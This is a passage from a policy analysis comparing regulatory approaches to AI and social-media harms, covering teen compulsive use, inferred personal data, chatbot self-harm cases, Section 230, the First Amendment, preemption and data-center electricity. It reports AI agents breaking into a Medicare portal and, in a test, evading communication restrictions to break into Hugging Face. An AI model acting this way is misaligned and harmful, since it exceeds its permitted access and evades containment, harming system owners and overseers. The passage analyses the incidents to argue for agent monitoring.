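The EU has already dealt with one of these barriers through a general law, the Data Act. From January 12, 2027, cloud providers may not charge customers for switching to a competitor. A small AI developer could then move to whichever provider had the cheapest chips. That should make computing more affordable and competition fairer, but it might also speed up the AI development that Sanders wants to slow.

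## Which harms each approach reaches, and how early

The approaches address different harms. Cheaper switching between cloud providers won't help a teenager who can't stop using Instagram, for example, and a curfew on notifications won't lower electricity bills. The table below compares the three approaches on five harms.

| Harm | Business-model tools | Capability tools | Infrastructure tools | What the best tool misses |
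|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use by teenagers | Design rule before launch; state suit after harm | Almost none | None for servers already running | Adults, and teenagers who pass as adults |
| Misuse of personal data | Limit or ban before collection; suit afterwards | Test of what a model can infer, before release | Almost none | Facts that people infer with a chatbot |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Chatbot safety law before launch; suit after harm | Test of the model's replies before each release | None | Failures that appear only in long conversations |
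| AI agent that breaks into a system | Suit after the break-in | Containment and monitoring during training; incident report afterwards | Limits on a training site's internet access | New ways around the containment |
| Higher local electricity bills | None directly | None | Tariff or contract before connection | Price rises across a regional grid |

### Instagram's notifications

A compute threshold would not have changed Instagram's notifications. Ordinary software can alert a phone whenever someone likes a photo, and a curfew from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. needs only a clock. Meta does use AI models to choose what to show people, but these have been too small for the thresholds. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta described ranking models trained with up to about as much compute as GPT-3 or Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and 2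 trillion training tokens, so it took about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because California's frontier law addresses catastrophic risks, which don't include a teenager losing sleep. If Meta used a frontier model to write its notifications, the law might cover the model, but Meta could still send the notifications at 2 a.m. The EU AI Act comes closer by banning AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that ban depends on how a company uses AI, regardless of the model's size.

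### Personal data that nobody collected

Data rules work best when a company has to collect a fact before it can misuse it. AI models can often infer that fact instead. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to work out traits such as their location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

European law treats a guess about an identifiable person as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to make one. A regulator would struggle to find all the individual users who make such guesses with a chatbot. A test before release could measure how well a model makes them, but a developer would find it hard to remove this skill because it comes from the model's general ability to understand what people write.

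### Chatbots and self-harm

Lawsuits reached this harm early, although only after children had died. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the advocacy organization's fall 2024 suit against Character.AI, filed for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died, as the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI for damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* points out that such an order "amounts to public policy." OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued, before any court had ruled.

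Developers can also test for this harm before release. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies in 91 percent of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people if it has 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week as difficult as those in the test, a 9 percent failure rate would mean about 108,000 people getting a bad reply every week. The true number should be lower, since most real conversations are probably easier. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, which a test made of short ones would miss.

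California's frontier law doesn't require this kind of test because it covers only catastrophic risks. Another California law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, whatever the size of the model. Companies must have a procedure for preventing replies that encourage suicide, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions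 without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
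| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach |

The damage was small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed aggregated medical statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident "utterly unacceptable." OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

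A consumer-protection suit could have done almost nothing to prevent this. OpenAI hadn't sold the agent to anyone, Services Australia wasn't its customer, and the break-in didn't depend on a misleading statement. A state could have challenged OpenAI's general safety claims, but it would have needed evidence about internal tests that OpenAI itself hadn't properly reviewed. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs did sue OpenAI over ChatGPT that month, for public nuisance and violations of the state's deceptive-practices law. Even an immediate victory would probably have changed ChatGPT but not the internal agent.

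Testing before release would have come too late as well, because the breach happened during OpenAI's own training and evaluation. A rule would have had to cover that stage, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked and stop any that probed a server for weaknesses. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to this than a license for public release, because it includes government tests before internal use.

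Reporting deadlines would have helped a little. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and OpenAI took another 29 to tell Services Australia. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report 26 days earlier. But neither deadline would have shortened the delay before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the report would have gone to an American state office. California's law probably didn't require a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk.

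An infrastructure rule could have cut the training site off from the open internet. This would have prevented the breach if the barrier held, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing ordinary online research. Barriers can also fail. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got around restrictions on communicating with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

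The Australian government has set up a taskforce to find out whether the breach was illegal and whether current law is adequate. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Electricity bills

Only infrastructure rules directly address higher electricity bills. A large tax on advertising might leave Meta with less money for data centers, but another company could build them and use the same power.

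A utility can make a data center pay for its own connection and reserved power before it opens, as AEP Ohio does. The gap is in the regional market. PJM, whose grid includes both Ohio and Virginia, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price in most of its territory was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would have paid about $32 for the first year if its utility passed on the full price. For the second, it would have paid

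0.003 MW × $269.92 × 365 ≈ $296.

Data centers caused only part of this increase. But even if Ohio's regulators write an excellent contract for every data center in the state, those contracts won't protect residents from the effect of new Virginia data centers on the auction.

### Five years from evidence to settlement

Meta's internal research on teenagers became public in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The states sued 25 months after the documents appeared, and Meta settled 34 months later, when a girl who had turned 13 at the time of publication was within weeks of turning 18.

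In September 2024, while the suits were pending, Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into accounts with stricter default settings, including muted notifications overnight. On this point, the settlement mainly made such protections enforceable.

Testing before release can work much faster, if someone is required to act on the results. Before OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had no power to delay the release. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good, and began withdrawing the update three days later.

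Advance rules can also take years to write, and they act early only on harms that arise after they take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before Haugen's documents appeared. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations, and the Commission couldn't fine the models' developers until August 2026, the month Meta settled.

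Supporters of liability can fairly say that the AI Act's drafters had to guess which systems would matter, while Judge Biedscheid could work from Meta's documents and the testimony of educators and police. This is a good argument for dealing with Instagram's features in court. But Biedscheid still had to predict what a 90-hour monthly cap would do, and much of the evidence came from harm that teenagers had already suffered.

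A minor incident can also provide evidence. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it showed that an agent on an ordinary research task can break into a government server. If lawmakers now required developers to monitor internal agents, they would be responding to an actual event. They would have to guess much more when regulating a model that might help someone make a new biological weapon.

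### Harms too large to pay for

Liability also deters too little when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can lose no more than $500 billion, so liability alone gives it a reason to spend only up to $500 million a year, one-twentieth as much.

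Insurance may not cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI developers, says Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that such harm could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

Shavell's problem hardly arises with Instagram, since Meta can afford up to $18 billion over a decade. It doesn't arise with the Medicare breach either, because the damage was minor. The case for acting early is strongest for the disasters with the least direct evidence, so lawmakers can't wait for the kind of proof the states had against Meta.

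### The suit to halt frontier AI

In the complaint that cites Anthropic's warning, four nonprofits are trying to use a business-conduct law to limit AI capability. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state joined others in suing Meta in 2023.

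California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop unlawful or unfair business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it violates some other law, and the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta argue that these developers are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can hack other people's computers or escape their developers' control.

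Private groups can sue under this law only if the conduct has cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna, as long as the group had spent the resources on its existing mission and not on the lawsuit.

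In one of the states' deception cases, a New Mexico jury punished Meta for reassuring people about risks it knew of. The nonprofits instead quote AI executives' public statements about the danger, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." These statements would be a poor basis for a deception claim, but they help the nonprofits argue that the companies are knowingly taking an unacceptable risk.

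The nonprofits are seeking a court order rather than damages. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would bar each developer from building or deploying systems more capable than the best ones it had on the day of filing. The order would also stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

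Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no reported ruling.

The nonprofits have a much better case that developers sometimes lose control of their agents than that a judge should freeze the technology. Hetzscholdt reaches a similar view and adds that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Regulators can test and restrict medicines even when people don't fully understand how they work. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were also doubtful about suing to prevent a disaster. In New Mexico, Biedscheid required future harm to be highly probable. A California judge doesn't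 have to follow that ruling, but a 25 percent chance of a bad future would not meet its standard.

The order would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a developer trained a model that wrote better software than its predecessor but gave worse medical advice. The judge would have to decide whether that model was more capable overall, and would need access to unreleased systems to check. The same problems make it difficult to write a capability limit into a statute, and a court has fewer engineers than a specialist agency could hire.

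People may bring such cases anyway because they have given up on legislators. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an earlier plaintiff from Hawaii writes that state bills had died early and that waiting for harm before acting might be too late. Some states are also asking courts to limit development. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Tuoi Tre News reported in November that the request was still pending. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, although the recent break-ins could equally explain the pause. The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

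The developers also face a business-conduct claim. A September 2026 antitrust suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

A narrower order would have a better chance than the freeze the nonprofits want. A judge could require developers to monitor agents during training, keep them away from outside systems they have no permission to use, and promptly warn anyone whose computers the agents enter. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins support each of those requirements, and the judge wouldn't have to decide whether one model is more capable than another.

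## Legal limits on each approach

Section 230 and the First Amendment limit lawsuits and statutes aimed at social networks. Rules for AI models raise similar free-speech questions, as well as a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should write them. Officials have more secure authority over land and electricity, but they can use it only for purposes related to those resources.

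### Features and posts under Section 230

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Congress didn't define "publisher," and the states' cases depend heavily on what the word means.

Massachusetts sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively and of misleading the public about the app's safety. The complaint describes about 40 types of notification, videos that play automatically, posts that disappear after a day, and a deliberate delay when users refresh the feed, which the state compares to a slot machine. Meta sought dismissal under Section 230, but the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, refused on April 10, 2026, in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another*.

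Meta argued that a publisher is anyone in the business of publishing, so Section 230 covers its decisions about how, when and to whom it shows users' posts. Several federal courts have used similar language. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court in New York rejected legal claims against Facebook over an algorithm that had allegedly brought Hamas's messages to interested readers.

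The Massachusetts court chose a narrower meaning from defamation law, following *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, a 2022 federal appeals decision. On this reading, Section 230 bars a claim only if the company passed on someone else's information and the content of that information caused the harm. The judges found support in the law's history. In 1995 a New York judge held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy had removed other offensive posts. Congress passed Section 230 the next year so that services could moderate posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

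Suppose one teenager stops eating after Instagram shows her posts about extreme diets, and another loses sleep because the feed never ends. Under the Massachusetts ruling, Section 230 would block a claim over the diet posts because the harm comes from their content. A claim over the lost sleep could go ahead if the endless feed would have caused it regardless of what the posts were about. The deception claims survive because Meta made the reassuring statements itself.

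The court agreed with Meta on one point, that Section 230 protects a company from being sued as well as from having to pay. Courts in several other states, including California and Texas, have held the same. A platform in Massachusetts can therefore appeal immediately instead of after a trial. But the court declined to follow the federal judge in the multistate case, who had applied Section 230 to some similar claims about features. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments about the federal judge's decision in January 2026.

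In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that the Massachusetts ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. He has a point, because an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if the posts interest them. The court replied that almost everything a platform does involves posts and that Congress didn't grant immunity for all of it. This reply works better for notifications than for ranking, since a ranking algorithm prolongs use by choosing particular posts. The court also had to assume that the state's accusations were true, whereas at trial a state would have to prove that the features themselves hurt children.

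Meta's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) shows that the company was preparing to take the Massachusetts ruling to the US Supreme Court. Meta's August settlement with the states did not decide any of these questions. The lawyer Jessica Nall said in the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation* (2026) that an appeal of the New Mexico judgment might decide them.

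OpenAI has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than Meta does. ChatGPT generates its own replies, so OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that somebody else provided them.

### Feeds as protected speech

States avoid Section 230 by arguing that Instagram's features are Meta's own conduct. Meta can then answer that this conduct is also its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as a trade-off in which less protection under Section 230 should mean more under the First Amendment. The Massachusetts trial judge held that the First Amendment didn't apply because the state was suing over conduct and product design, according to *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE. The state's high court didn't rule on the question.

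The leading Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that Facebook makes protected editorial choices when it applies its content rules to its main feed. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online."

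When a law does restrict speech, its chance of surviving a court challenge depends largely on whether it singles out particular subjects or messages. If it does, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Other speech restrictions face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

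Courts have ruled both for and against parts of California's 2024 feed law, SB 976. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that the state probably couldn't make platforms hide like counts from minors. The panel applied strict scrutiny because a like count is information, and it found that California had less restrictive options. One was to encourage voluntary filters, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. But the panel let California require platforms to make minors' accounts private by default, because that rule applies regardless of what a minor posts.

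Virginia tried to limit children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the law in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or online shopping, so officials would have had to consider a service's subject matter to decide whether the limit applied. For example, a child could have watched a long religious program on a streaming service but would have needed a parent's permission to watch more than an hour of a church service on YouTube.

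Judge Giles thought the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, so removing the exemptions might not save it. In her view, a state may enforce a parent's ban but may not impose its own and leave parents to lift it. Virginia's attorney general promised to appeal, according to Nuechterlein (2026).

California had more success regulating the feed itself. Besides requiring a parent's consent for a minor's personalized feed, SB 976 makes platforms let parents limit time on that feed, with the limit set to one hour a day by default. Meta, Google and TikTok each asked federal judge Edward Davila to block these rules. Davila (2026) refused on August 5 in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*.

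The companies had explained how their feeds work. Meta starts with a pool of posts and removes those that break its rules. Its models then estimate the chance that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and Meta combines these estimates into one score. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*, Judge Davila treated the removal of posts as expressive, because people had written rules that reflected their values. He found no comparable message in the scoring, and wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror" that shows users their own interests.

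*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) criticizes the ruling because a real feed mixes content rules with predictions about what users want, and people choose the goal of those predictions. It is also unclear why moral judgment should matter so much, since a newspaper editor who picks stories purely to sell copies still has First Amendment protection. Davila's reasoning might even let Meta gain more protection easily, by ranking posts partly for educational value and arguing that its feed now carries a message.

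The California and Virginia laws both contain a one-hour default, but California's applies only to the personalized feed, so minors can still search for and watch anything they like. That difference helps explain the opposite results, although Judge Giles's objection to state-imposed defaults seems to apply to California's law as well. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August, Judge Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

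Rules about data affect speech less directly than rules about feeds, but the First Amendment can still apply. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for drug marketing while allowing other uses. A limit on collecting data, regardless of how it will be used, should therefore be easier to defend than a ban on using the same data for ads. Courts can also block laws that are too vague. In a 2026 decision also named *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing another law's limits on the use of children's data and on manipulative design, because the state hadn't clearly defined what it was prohibiting.

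### Settlement by pressure

Meta's settlement contains several rules that judges have stopped states from imposing by law.

| Restriction for minors | As a state law | In Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule | On by default |
| Daily time limit | Federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour limit; California may enforce its one-hour default for personalized feeds | Two hours across Meta's platforms |
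| No notifications at night | Federal judge blocked California's rule | On by default |
| Personalized feed | California may require a parent's consent | Stays the default |
| Age checks | Ninth Circuit found the challenge to California's rule premature | Required within a year |

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls this jawboning, in which officials press a middleman to restrict speech they couldn't restrict directly. His main precedent is the Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 decision for the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York financial regulator of threatening companies to make them stop doing business with the group. The Court held that officials may try to persuade but may not use state power to punish or suppress views they dislike.

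Kosseff's best examples concern content, such as the settlement's requirement that Meta reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content," which includes gambling and "risky stunts." He also fears that age checks will make it harder for adults to use the apps anonymously. He gives little weight to the parties' declaration that they agreed "freely and voluntarily," because Meta had warned that it could owe as much as $1.4 trillion. Even a company with strong constitutional defenses might well settle rather than risk losing that much. If Meta thought it had even a 1.3 percent chance of owing the full amount, its expected loss would have been about $18.2 billion, more than the settlement's maximum of $17.1 billion.

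Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, defends the deal because Meta agreed to it, so the First Amendment objections that would stop a legislature don't apply. He acknowledges that the terms are far-reaching. Meta must interrupt repeated exposure to topics such as dieting, which may be harmless in a single post but damaging in large quantities. He doubts that a legislature would ever try anything as detailed as the ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

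The Supreme Court has accepted part of this defense. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), it held that a consent judgment can include more than a court could have ordered after a trial. Companies give up possible defenses whenever they settle, and Meta had expensive lawyers and a judge to hear its objections. The states also sued Meta over its own product, whereas the New York regulator allegedly threatened insurers to hurt a group whose opinions she opposed.

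But the Court added in the Cleveland case that a settlement can't dispose of the claims of people who didn't agree to it. Meta can give up its own right to send notifications at midnight, but it has a much weaker basis for giving up a teenager's right to read lawful posts or an adult's right to remain anonymous. So Kosseff's argument is strong against the content limits and age checks, but weak against the terms that mainly restrict Meta's own conduct.

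### AI models and the First Amendment

Testing an AI model for hacking ability raises few free-speech problems, because the developer can still say whatever it likes. A free-speech objection would be stronger if officials tested a chatbot's political opinions and punished the developer for the results.

Disclosure rules compel companies to speak, so judges examine what they must reveal. The Supreme Court gives states some room to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit still blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A federal judge also blocked the part of SB 976 that required platforms to report how many minors use them. But in March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data,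 which xAI had challenged, according to PPC Land.

The safety frameworks that California and New York require contain both fact and opinion. A description of who can access a model's weights is factual, but an assessment of whether the model might cause a catastrophe involves opinion on a disputed subject. A developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position on that subject. The states can reply that each company writes its own framework and can express its doubts there.

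Licensing is the approach most vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. A developer would first have to show that releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government couldn't require an export license for encryption source code, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse one. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2001, another federal appeals court upheld a judge's ban on publishing code for copying DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

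Model weights look more like the DVD code, because people can read and discuss source code but learn little from reading billions of numbers. Chatbot replies are closer to ordinary speech, although in May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the company's replies as protected. A license that depended on hacking tests would therefore have a fair chance in court. Published standards and a deadline for the government's answer would improve that chance, since *Bernstein* was decided partly on the basis of the government's unlimited discretion.

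### What a president can do alone

A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but generally can't create new duties for private companies. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models stays within it because companies choose whether to give the government access.

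The export controls on Anthropic's models had a firmer legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners in the United States. It also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. But it doesn't give the department general authority over what Americans use at home. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. A company that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so the same order might be much less effective next time.

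Other old statutes provide less authority. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defense, to make developers report large training runs, but that law is better suited to collecting information than to approving software. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which makes it riskier to extend an old law to a new technology.

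### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can displace state law, as it did in Section 230. A president's order can't do so on its own, and a federal agency can do so only within the authority Congress gave it.

President Trump tried to work within these limits in his executive order of December 11, 2025. He set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. It isn't clear that the FCC has this power, because Congress created it to regulate communications networks, which AI models are not.

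The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its central claim is that no president or agency can erase these laws. EPIC is right that the order cannot, but agencies can override state law when Congress has authorized them to.

The task force also has to find a legal ground for each suit. It could argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. California could similarly argue that SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026, treats a court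 fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times but has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have blocked some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

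The draft covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That description fits SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it fits a companion-chatbot law such as SB 243 less well and hardly fits a general ban on deceiving consumers. Under that wording, a state could have lost its frontier-safety law but kept its suit against OpenAI. The main proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed, so the state laws remain in force unless a judge blocks them.

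### Land, permits and electricity

States have long had broad power over land use, and they delegate much of it to towns and counties. The Supreme Court approved zoning in 1926. In 2002 it held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require the government to compensate landowners, although it suggested that judges be more skeptical of pauses longer than a year. New York's expected one-year pause on data center permits is therefore fairly safe. Maine's, which would have lasted about a year and a half, might have needed more justification.

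A town's power over building permits covers a building's effects on its surroundings. When a town attaches a condition to a permit, the Supreme Court requires the condition to be connected to the project's effects and its cost to be roughly proportional to them. If a data center would use 10 percent of the capacity of a new $30 million water plant, the town could justify charging the developer about $3 million. It couldn't require the developer to make its chatbot safer, because the chatbot's safety is unrelated to the data center's water use. The same limit applies to a utility commission.

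States regulate retail electricity sales and power plants, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Most of Texas is an exception because its grid is largely separate from those of other states. Authority over large data centers is less clear because they buy power at retail but may connect directly to a transmission line. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to claim authority over such connections for customers above 20 megawatts. If FERC does so, states could have less control over when a data center gets power, but a town could still refuse to rezone the land.

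Congress could go further and limit local control over data centers, as it has for other infrastructure. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which contains Section 230, bars towns from rejecting a cell tower over fears about its radio signals if the tower meets federal safety limits. For interstate gas pipelines, federal approval can override local zoning. The White House has so far been more cautious. The December 2025 order told officials drafting a federal AI law not to override state rules on data centers, apart from general changes to permitting. The administration has also offered federal land for data centers. Towns can't zone that land, but a private developer there may still need state environmental permits.

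### Closeness to speech and precision

The rules closest to speech may be the hardest to defend, and officials may have the firmest authority where their tools are least precise. The like-count ruling fits this pattern because California was trying to hide information from readers. Construction pauses also fit, since they are relatively secure legally but apply equally whether a building would serve a dangerous model or a video feed.

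Whether a rule survives a First Amendment challenge seems to depend less on how close its target is to speech than on whether officials have to consider the subject or message of lawful speech. New Mexico won a $375 million deception verdict against Meta over the company's own statements, which are about as close to speech as a target can be, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading claims about a product. California may regulate personalized feeds, for now, and its officials need to know only whether a platform used a child's data to rank posts. Virginia may not enforce its time limit, which would have required officials to decide whether a service was mainly about sports.

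Measures with firm legal authority can also be precise. An electricity tariff is a precise way to deal with electricity bills, and is imprecise only when used to slow AI. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic rested on a statute and named two models, but it was imprecise in whom it affected, because it cut off Americans whom the department had no clear power to stop.

Targeting an infrastructure rule more narrowly can also make it easier to challenge in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A limit that applies to every building above 20 megawatts is unlikely to face the same objection. A state that paused only the data centers that run social networks or chatbots would address the harms it cared about more directly, but the companies could argue that the pause, like the Minnesota tax, burdened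 speech by singling out a few companies.

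## Which companies are covered, and the effect on competition

A law that covers every company burdens thousands that pose no danger, but one that singles out a few is easier to attack in court, as happened with Minnesota's newspaper tax. Lawmakers therefore usually choose a trigger, a measurable fact about a company or its products that brings the company under the law. The trigger also affects competition, because companies that don't meet it avoid costs that their larger rivals have to pay.

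### Five triggers and three invented companies

Suppose a state wants to regulate three companies. Plaza is a social network with 80 million monthly users, $20 billion in annual revenue and its own 300-megawatt data center. Its largest AI model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it spends $400 million a year on general-purpose AI research. Spark is an AI lab with 60 employees, $30 million in revenue and 1 million users. It spends $600 million a year of its investors' money on research and has trained a frontier model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Hangar is a cloud provider with $6 billion in revenue. It trains no models and has no consumer users, but it owns a 500-megawatt data center and rents chips to Spark.

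The table applies five triggers. The compute and revenue triggers come from California's SB 53, the user trigger from Europe's Digital Services Act, the power trigger from the Sanders bill, and the research trigger from a proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan.

| Trigger | Line | Plaza | Spark | Hangar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
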